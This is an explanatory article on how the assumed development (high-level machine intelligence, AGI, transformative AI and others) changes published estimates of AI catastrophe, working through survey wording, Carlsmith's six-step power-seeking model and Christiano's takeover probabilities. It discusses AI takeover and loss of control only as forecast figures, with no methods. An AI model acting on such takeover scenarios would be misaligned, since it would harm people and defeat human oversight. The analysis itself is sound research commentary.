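# How the choice of conditioning event changes estimates of AI catastrophe

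## What it means for an estimate to assume an event

Researchers, forecasters and grantmakers have published many estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. People in the field often call this probability "P(doom)", and the published values cover almost the whole range from zero to one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, cites a mean of 14.4% from a survey of AI researchers and an estimate of 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI itself and partly because they are answering different questions. Many estimates assume that a particular development happens first, for example that someone builds an AI able to do every job a person can do, and the assumed development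 varies from one estimate to the next.

An estimate's conditioning event, E, is the development the estimator assumes will happen. The outcome, D, is the catastrophe whose probability is being estimated. A figure of 15% is the probability of D given E if the estimator assumed E, but the overall probability of D if the estimator allowed for the chance that E never happens.

### Counting futures

Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 ways the rest of the century could go, all equally likely. In 60, someone builds AI of some specified power, and in the other 40 nobody does. A catastrophe happens in 12 of the 60. One also happens in 2 of the 40, perhaps because a weaker AI helped someone start a war or release a pathogen.

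| | Catastrophe (D) | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event occurs (E) | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Event does not occur | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

The conditional probability, P(D|E), is the share of futures containing the event that end in catastrophe, which is 12 out of 60, or 20%. The unconditional probability, P(D), is the share across all 100 futures, including the 40 without the event, which is 14%. Both numbers follow from the same beliefs, so the forecaster could honestly publish either.

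An identity that textbooks call the law of total probability connects the two:

P(D) = P(D|E) P(E) + P(D|not E) P(not E)

P(E), the chance that the event happens, is 60%, so P(not E) is 40%. P(D|not E), the chance of catastrophe if the event does not happen, is 2 out of 40, or 5%. The chance of both the event and a catastrophe is P(D|E) P(E) = 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. The chance of a catastrophe without the event is P(D|not E) P(not E) = 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. These add up to the 14% overall chance of catastrophe.

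P(D) is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so it always lies between them, and P(E) determines where. Another forecaster might agree that catastrophe strikes one in five of the futures with the event and one in twenty of those without it, but think that only 30 futures in 100 contain the event. This person's unconditional probability would be 9.5%. The two forecasters agree about how dangerous the technology would be and differ only over how likely anyone is to build it.

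The identity holds for any consistent set of beliefs, whether or not they are reasonable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyzes routes to a civilization-scale catastrophe, uses the same multiplication rule and calls the result "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate or causal proof". If P(D|E) is higher than P(D|not E), the event may be the cause, but futures in which someone builds very powerful AI may also have fiercer rivalry between states, which would cause some of the danger.

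### Why estimators condition

Conditioning lets people argue separately about whether anyone will build a given kind of AI and what would happen if someone did. Computing power, money and the pace of research affect whether it gets built, while what happens next depends on other things, such as whether its developers can control it. Someone may have a considered view on only one of these questions.

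Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, built this separation into an essay contest. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, posed two questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined roughly as an AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. One was the probability that developers produce AGI by January 1, 2043. The other was the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over an AGI system, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Each essay had to address only one of the questions.

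### Three kinds of published figure

A conditional figure gives P(D|E) and leaves out P(E). The largest source of such figures is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported for the research group AI Impacts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median share for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

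A multiplied-through figure includes the event's own probability as one of its factors. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one route to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened. The opening step, that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI, got 65%. The later steps got 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, and the product of all six is about 5%. Drop the 65% and the remaining factors multiply to about 8%, which is the conditional figure inside Carlsmith's estimate. Readers with other forecasts of AI progress can put their own number in place of the 65%, and Carlsmith encourages them to. (In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.)

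A product of this sort covers only P(D|E) P(E), the probability of a catastrophe in which the event occurs. Carlsmith therefore describes the 5% as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that happen without one of the steps, including some in which the AI falls short of the definition.

Other estimates have no stated conditioning event. Grace and colleagues also asked a random subset of their respondents for the probability that "future AI advances" cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was again 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Each respondent had to decide which advances were likely to come, and readers can't tell from the answers what they decided.

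The three 5% figures therefore mean different things. One is a median that assumes high-level machine intelligence arrives. Another is one author's product of probabilities, which accounts for the chance that the technology does not arrive by 2070. The third is a median from a question that leaves respondents to account for whether it arrives. The survey means are 16.2% when the question specifies no event and 9% when it does. An unconditional probability can exceed the conditional one only if catastrophe is more likely without the event than with it, and probably few AI researchers believe that. The question format more likely explains the gap. One question had respondents spread 100% over five possibilities, while the other asked for a single number, and only the single-number question mentioned disempowerment. Even within one survey, differences in wording can evidently affect estimates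 more than conditioning on the event does.

### What counts as the catastrophe

A change in the outcome being estimated is easy to mistake for a change in the event an estimate assumes, since the same word can be used before and after either change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that "doom" can refer to existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, which are different outcomes.

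Extinction means that no people remain. In permanent disempowerment, people may survive, but they lose control over their future and never regain it. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Most writers on the subject would count permanent disempowerment by AI as an existential catastrophe, but the definition doesn't require this. Carlsmith's last factor, 95%, is the probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The remaining 5% allows for the possibility that the AI systems in charge would make a good future anyway.

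The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and other forecasters, instead defines a catastrophe by its death toll. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's paper on a survey from May and June 2026, sets the threshold at the deaths, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. Humanity could recover from such a catastrophe. It could also lose its potential without one, for example through a gradual institutional change that permanently removes meaningful human agency, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes. Since either outcome can happen without the other, no general rule converts the probability of one into the probability of the other.

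Similar terms are also used for milder outcomes. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks were more than 10% likely to cause "catastrophic" outcomes, which included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The experts were also assuming that nobody acts to reduce the risks over the next five years, which is a condition on policy rather than on what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates depend heavily on how severe the outcome must be. The median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2050, the median expert gave 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Assuming rapid rather than slow progress multiplies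 the estimate by five, while switching to the milder outcome multiplies it by at least twelve.

Estimators also restrict the cause of the outcome. The Open Philanthropy contest counted only catastrophes from loss of control over an AGI system, and Carlsmith counted only those in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. A narrower cause ought to lower the estimate, but in the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who considered only human inability to control advanced AI gave a median of 10%, while those who considered AI advances of any kind gave 5%. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the result is a reason not to read much into small differences between surveys.

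### The parts of an event

A fully specified conditioning event has a threshold, a date, and a way to decide whether it happened. The events assumed in published estimates often lack at least one of these.

The threshold is the standard that an AI system, or its effect on the world, must meet. It covers how capable the AI must be and whether someone must have built or used it. Carlsmith's first step requires only that the systems be possible and affordable to build, whereas the Open Philanthropy contest's condition was that developers produce AGI. If people could build such a system but chose not to, only Carlsmith's condition would be met.

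The date in a condition limits which futures count. Grace and colleagues set no date when they asked respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence, so its arrival in 2035 and its arrival in 2300 both satisfy the condition. When estimates with dates are multiplied, the dates need to match. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, published a 20% chance of AGI by January 1, 2043, and a 15% chance of extinction or a drastic loss of potential through loss of control, given AGI by 2070. The 15% applies to every future with AGI by 2070, but the 20% leaves out those in which AGI arrives between 2043 and 2070. The 15% should therefore be multiplied by the probability of AGI by 2070, which must be at least 20%. Multiplying the two published figures gives only a lower bound, 3%.

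The method for deciding whether the event happened gets the least attention. Carlsmith concedes that the six premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, where someone has to rule on each question. Schukraft and Favaloro call AGI "notoriously thorny" to define and welcomed essays on neighboring concepts. That suited a contest meant to inform a grantmaker's thinking, but two entrants could give the same probability for different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has used a vote. According to the wording of an earlier round, reproduced in a critical forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, panelists will choose at the end of 2030 whether "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress best matches what happened. A vote always yields an answer, but it makes the event depend partly on who sits on the panel in 2030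 and how they read the descriptions.

Five conditioning events recur in the published estimates:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in the AI Impacts surveys, means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labor (FAOL), in the same surveys, means that for every occupation machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.
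- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, with a standard that each source sets for itself.
- Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- APS systems, Carlsmith's term, are AI systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

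## High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about the first two of these events, HLMI and FAOL. For both, they told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Both definitions would be met if machines could do all the work, even if employers kept hiring people.

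The main difference is that machines must outdo human workers at "every task" for HLMI and at "any occupation" for FAOL. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that outdo people at every task should also outdo them at every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and it could arrive earlier because some tasks may not belong to any occupation.

### Two forecasts for nearly the same thing

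The researchers forecast that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive before full automation of labor (FAOL). 1,714 of them gave forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, each supplying three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The averaged forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It gives FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

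The earlier rounds of the survey in 2016 and 2022 produced the same reversal. The table gives the year by which each event has a 50% chance.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

A gap this wide is unlikely to have appeared in three separate rounds by chance. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes it, but they suggest several possible explanations.

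Conditioning could itself explain part of the difference. Respondents were told to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" before the HLMI question, but not before the FAOL question. The 2047 date is therefore a conditional forecast, while the 2116 date also reflects any wars, economic collapses or halts to research that respondents expect. Expecting such disruptions would push the FAOL date later, but respondents would have to be very pessimistic for this to account for the whole 69-year gap.

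The questions leading up to each forecast also differed. The FAOL group first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the FAOL question. The HLMI group had no such prompt and may have pictured a very capable general machine without looking for a task it couldn't do.

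In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues floated two more explanations that they left out of the journal version of October 2025. Respondents might think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, in which case FAOL would have to wait for robotics. The respondents' own nominations for the last occupation to go count somewhat against this. The commonest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. (AI researchers may of course overrate the difficulty of jobs like their own.)

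The preprint also suggests that respondents took FAOL to require employers to adopt the machines, despite being instructed otherwise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes the same mistake, describing FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists with time to read carefully misread the definition, some respondents hurrying through a questionnaire probably did too.

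Phrasing can also change the estimated date of the same event. Half the respondents received a probability and supplied a year, and the other half received a year and supplied a probability. For HLMI, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away. The FAOL date is more sensitive to phrasing because its 50% point is 93 years away, and the years shown to the second group usually went no further than 50 years ahead. Beyond that, the second group's estimates are extrapolated from the fitted curve.

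Converting a conditional risk estimate into an unconditional one requires the probability of the conditioning event, P(E), which is hard to pin down because of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. For 2047, the survey supports a P(E) of 50% if the event is HLMI and between 10% and 50% if it is FAOL, although the two definitions describe almost the same state of the world. The forecasts are also three years old, and they were changing quickly when Grace and colleagues collected them. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance had moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months since the previous survey.

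### The four questions about catastrophe

Grace and colleagues asked all respondents the question about long-run impact, which assumed HLMI. They also asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction, none of which assumed HLMI. The results below come from their paper and from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which gives the exact wordings.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
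|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming HLMI, its long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

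Of the four questions, the one that assumes HLMI will be developed has the lowest mean estimate, by more than five percentage points. If most of the danger depends on HLMI, that question should have the highest mean.

A forecaster would need odd beliefs for both means to be right. Suppose someone gives a 9% chance of catastrophe assuming HLMI, a 16.2% chance of catastrophe overall, and a 90% chance that HLMI eventually arrives. The futures with HLMI then contribute 0.90 × 9% = 8.1 percentage points to the overall risk. The remaining 8.1 points must come from the 10% of futures without HLMI, so 81% of those futures would have to end in an AI catastrophe. This forecaster would have to expect AI that falls short of HLMI to cause as many catastrophes as HLMI itself. Someone who gave HLMI only a 50% chance would still need 23.4% of the futures without it to end in an AI catastrophe. These beliefs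 are not contradictory, since a weaker AI could in principle destroy humanity before anyone developed HLMI.

### Why the figure that assumes HLMI is lower

Luck in the random assignment is the easiest explanation to rule out, because nearly all the same people answered both kinds of question. The three groups that answered the extinction questions total 2,637 people, or 95% of participants, and 97% of participants answered the question that assumed HLMI. The mean answer was 9% on the HLMI question and about 16.6% on the three extinction questions pooled.

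The outcomes differ, which could explain much of the gap between the means. Read literally, "extremely bad" is the broader phrase. It should include extinction, permanent disempowerment and anything comparably bad, which should make the HLMI figure higher. But extinction is the only example given, and respondents who pictured people surviving under the control of machines might have counted that as "on balance bad", a milder category with a mean of 18%. If about two fifths of that 18% represented permanent disempowerment, the gap would disappear.

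Nobody knows which outcomes respondents counted under each question. Grace and colleagues note that the answers to all four questions are close, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined may have involved extinction or disempowerment. The medians support this suggestion better than the means do. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, is more guarded in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, where she says it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in other kinds of risk.

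The question format probably matters as well. On the HLMI question, respondents split 100% across five outcomes, so giving more to catastrophe meant giving less to the others. The extinction questions asked for only a single probability. A person with no idea might write 50% for a yes-or-no question but 20% for each of five outcomes.

The distribution of answers fits this account. The shares of people answering 10% or more are fairly close, at 38% on the HLMI question and 47% on the extinction question with no time limit, but the mean answer to the extinction question is 1.8 times the mean answer to the HLMI question. The difference must lie largely among the high answers. If the people who answered below 10% averaged 2.5% on both questions, the rest would have averaged about 20% on the HLMI question and about 32% on the extinction question. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers,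 so readers could check how many of the high answers are exactly 50%.

The medians are less sensitive to all this, but they can also hide changes in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 5% is a popular choice, so the median can stay at 5% while the answers on either side of it shift substantially. Between 2022 and 2023, the median answer to the HLMI question did not change, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

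Assuming HLMI should probably have made little difference to the estimates, because the question set no date. A respondent who thinks HLMI is 90% likely to arrive someday, and who sees little danger otherwise, should give an overall figure about a tenth below the conditional one, or roughly 8% where the conditional figure is 9%. The mean on the undated extinction question was 16.2%. Differences in wording and format therefore seem to have doubled the figure, while dropping the assumption of HLMI should have lowered it by about one percentage point.

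The loss-of-control question also indicates how large these effects are. Its mean was 3.2 points higher than that of the question about AI advances of any kind, though it should have been lower because loss of control is a narrower cause.

Conditioning would matter far more for an event with an early deadline. The researchers thought HLMI by 2027 was 10% likely, so if the question had assumed it, the conditional figure could have been up to ten times the unconditional one. No wording effect within the survey is nearly that large.

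Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study, separate from their survey, in which Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. The low estimates came from people who first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that, to Grace's knowledge, this result has been found only once, and that researchers who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally have typed 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a fair reason to doubt that the 5% estimate is wrong by a factor of a million, but it doesn't rule out smaller errors, and even a factor of two is more than the assumption of HLMI should produce.

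### Other surveys and other meanings of HLMI

The abbreviation HLMI is older than the AI Impacts surveys, and others have used it for different thresholds. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This threshold is much lower than beating human workers at every task. A machine could meet it while being useless at a large minority of jobs and no better than average at the rest. A risk estimate conditional on HLMI in this sense would cover many futures that the AI Impacts definition leaves out.

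In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarize, 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences also rated the impact of HLMI on the scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Their median for "extremely bad" was 2%, whereas the AI Impacts surveys found 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The AI Impacts team has kept its questions almost identical, so its own figures at least refer to the same event. Its median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later rounds, even though its median for "extremely bad" did not change.

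More recently, the abbreviation HLMI has gained a third meaning. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters in its 2025 survey gave a median date of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This definition leaves out physical work. The date is 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts survey's 2047, but the change of definition may not explain all of the difference, because the 2025 survey asked different people about two years later, after AI had advanced.

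The 2023 round is still the latest from AI Impacts with published results. The group ran a fourth round in 2024 and said in its October 2025 FAQ that the results would come "soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written in early 2026, treats the 2023 figures as the most recent from a large expert survey.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of the researchers who responded said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. These results suggest that opinion has shifted, but the questions are too different to measure a trend, and a preference about speed can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

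### Estimates that assume human labor is obsolete

No published estimate of catastrophe seems to assume FAOL. Grace and colleagues came closest when they asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, including one in which near-full automation of labor leaves most people economically powerless. 47% of respondents thought this scenario an important concern. As the paper acknowledges, people may rate a scenario as concerning because they think it likely, because it would be very bad, or both, so the ratings can't be used as probabilities.

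The nearest case is a set of guesses that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published in 2023. Several concern the ten years after someone builds "powerful AI", which he described as AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

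*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post, reproduces the two parts of Christiano's takeover figure and charts his full set of estimates. He gave 15% to a takeover by AI systems that humans build, and 7% to a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. Takeover accounts for 11 points of the 20% he gave to most humans dying, and other causes account for the remaining 9. Takeover also makes up less than half of the 46% he gave to humanity ruining its prospects. The rest covers other ways that could happen during the upheaval.

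These figures are only imperfectly described as probabilities that assume human labor has become obsolete. The phrase "within ten years of building powerful AI" establishes when the ten years begin, but not whether the 46% assumes that someone builds such AI or already accounts for the chance that nobody does. The less certain a forecaster is that powerful AI is coming, the larger the difference between these two readings.

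Christiano's 15% for takeover explicitly includes anything that happens before human cognitive labor is basically obsolete, so some of those takeovers come before the event on which the other figures are conditioned. That event is also narrower than FAOL because it covers only cognitive labor. An AI could make accountants and programmers obsolete but leave surgeons and truck drivers in work. The event also requires that somebody has built the AI, whereas FAOL requires only that somebody could build it.

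Christiano's 46% is therefore hard to compare directly with the survey's 9%. The assumed events are similar, but "irreversibly messed up our future" covers far more than outcomes like extinction. The 46% is also one specialist's estimate, while the 9% is an average over thousands of researchers. Christiano's 20% for most humans dying is closer in severity to the survey's "extremely bad", though most humans could die without the species going extinct.

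Christiano's published estimates account for the efforts people will make to prevent a takeover. In replies to readers, Christiano raised the 15% estimate for human-built systems to about 50% on the assumption that nobody made any effort, while doubting that "no effort" describes a coherent possibility. This assumption about policy more than tripled the estimate without changing what the AI could do, a larger shift than any that comes from the choice between HLMI and FAOL.

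None of these numbers is very reliable. Christiano asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said that his answer to a single question might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. They are also out of date. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quote gives a rough timeframe but no percentage and no threshold for the AI involved, so it can't be used to update the 2023 figures.

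## AGI and transformative AI

Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), like those of HLMI and FAOL, describe what machines can do, whereas "transformative AI" (TAI) is defined by its effect on the world. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term at Open Philanthropy, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. People often call much smaller innovations transformative, so Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing the "extremely large magnitude" of the change it had in mind.

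### How AGI and TAI can come apart

A machine could match people at every intellectual task and still change little if it cost a thousand dollars an hour to run, if a government confined it to a few laboratories, or if businesses took decades to reorganize around it. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten discusses a forecast that treats ability and adoption separately. The forecast defines AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" and gives it a 25% chance by 2027. The commenter reads the forecast as giving an even chance that AI will actually do half of those jobs within ten years of AGI.

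AI could also transform the world without AGI. Karnofsky's examples include AI that reads scientific papers, generates hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and AI that makes mass surveillance far cheaper. Such systems might be useless at most other work. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 paper, notes that terms like AGI and HLMI focus most concern on systems that are human-like or very general. Karnofsky wanted a term that also covered narrower systems, because they could pose different but still serious dangers.

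Neither AGI nor transformative AI (TAI) implies the other, although Karnofsky thought that almost any AGI would probably turn out to be transformative. A risk estimate that assumes AGI therefore covers a different set of futures from one that assumes TAI. If a government builds an AGI and locks it away, that future counts only toward the estimate that assumes AGI. Such futures are probably safer than average, so including them should lower the estimate. A future in which narrow biology software transforms medicine and also helps someone make a devastating pathogen counts only toward the estimate that assumes TAI.

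### Measuring a transformation

"Comparable to the Industrial Revolution" leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition. AI would qualify by meeting any one of these descriptions:

- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of a human worker.
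- It is a technology with AI at its center, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and is itself the main driver of the transition.

AI would meet the description about jobs as soon as it could do the work, even if nobody had yet lost a job. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither the rough definition nor the detailed one strictly implies the other, but thought that AI meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. Using the detailed definition, he gave TAI at least a 10% chance within 20 years (by 2036).

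Later definitions of transformative AI use different thresholds. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) attributes to Karnofsky a requirement that the transition happen much faster than the earlier revolutions, but neither of Karnofsky's definitions includes it. Karnofsky's later version, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, is looser and requires AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". That post focuses on PASTA, AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA is defined by what the AI can do, and Karnofsky expected the transformation to follow from it.

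Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long forecast of TAI in 2020, quantified the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she describes TAI as a system or collection of systems "capable of causing" a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The world economy grows by 2% to 3% a year, so TAI would have to be able to raise growth to between 20% and 30%. The economy doubles in a little under four years at 20% annual growth and in less than three at 30%.

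A growth rate is easier to check than a comparison with history, but the words "capable of" make this version partly hypothetical. If regulators kept the software out of most industries, growth might stay at 3% even though the software could have produced 30%. Someone would then have to estimate what growth would have been without the restrictions. Even if growth reached 30%, economists could disagree about how much of it AI caused.

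### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI vary just as widely. Nick Beckstead's definition for the Future Fund's 2022 AI prize competition describes a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less, though different programs could do different jobs. Open Philanthropy (2023) dropped the hourly rate for its own contest and required AI that people can "quickly and affordably" train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less.

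More recent definitions often leave out physical work. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the top human level. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) requires only that AI could do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people.

The most detailed definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey, from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

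| Source | Range of work | Comparison | Cost limit | Physical work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead, 2022 | Any job, or an equally profound transformation | Anyone who can do the job | $25 an hour | Not excluded | Nobody named |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Nearly all valuable tasks | No skill level stated | About human cost | Not excluded | Nobody named |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Wide range of cognitive tasks, done autonomously | Top human capability | None | Not required | Nobody named |
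| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | Five times human cost | Excluded | Majority of panelists |
| FutureSearch, 2026 | Most purely cognitive labor | Human workers in general | Below human cost | Excluded | Nobody named |

None of these definitions is the strictest in every respect. An AI that did excellent legal and accounting work at four times a human's wage would meet LEAP's cost limit but exceed Open Philanthropy's. A cheap AI only as good as an average lawyer could satisfy Open Philanthropy's wording but not LEAP's. LEAP's requirement also applies to every mainly non-physical occupation, so one profession that remained too hard for AI could delay the event indefinitely.

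People who compare forecasts often have to overlook such differences. The FutureSearch tracker acknowledges that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that some of the researchers on its chart use its definition.

Even the LEAP definition is stated inconsistently. A footnote to the institute's own post describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That bar is higher than the 90th percentile used in the full definition, and the footnote omits the cost limit. Panelists presumably saw the full definition, but a reader who relied on the footnote would picture a different event.

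### When the LEAP panel expects AGI

LEAP's conditioning event is that more than half of the panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people selected for their record on short-range questions, also gave the event an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

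The heading of the institute's post gives the 2050 date without this assumption, which makes AGI sound closer than the experts think it is. Half of 80% is 40%, so their answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. (Multiplying one median by another is only approximate, because the same expert need not have given both.)

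In 2023, researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2047. HLMI includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it should come later than a less demanding event, but its date is earlier. The definitions alone can't explain this order, because the surveys asked different people and the HLMI question assumed that science would continue without major disruption.

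LEAP has not published a risk estimate that assumes AGI by this definition. Its catastrophe forecasts assume slow or rapid progress instead.

### How a demanding definition produces an estimate below 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered the Open Philanthropy contest with *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, which put the probability of AGI by January 1, 2043 at 0.4%. The contest's judges had put it between about 10% and about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that AGI is possible, thought that remarkable AI was likely by 2043, and considered even the AGI they were writing about "rather likely" by 2100. Their estimate is so low mainly because they required so much of an AGI.

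"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", an entry in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, uses "transformative AGI" to mean a system that meets the contest's definition, and lists impressive achievements that would fall short. One is an AI as intelligent as a person that writes best-selling books, publishes well-cited science and advises governments, but needs enormous computing resources. Another is a robot workforce that can do most human labor but is too expensive to replace low-wage workers. The paper sets the price limit at $25 an hour, including any robot bodies and a share of the training cost. This limit is deliberately generous, since the paper estimates that 90% of the world's workers earn less.

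They then multiplied ten probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
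| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The lowest figure, 16%, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. An AGI could therefore meet the price limit only if it needed far less computation than a brain, which they thought possible but unlikely.

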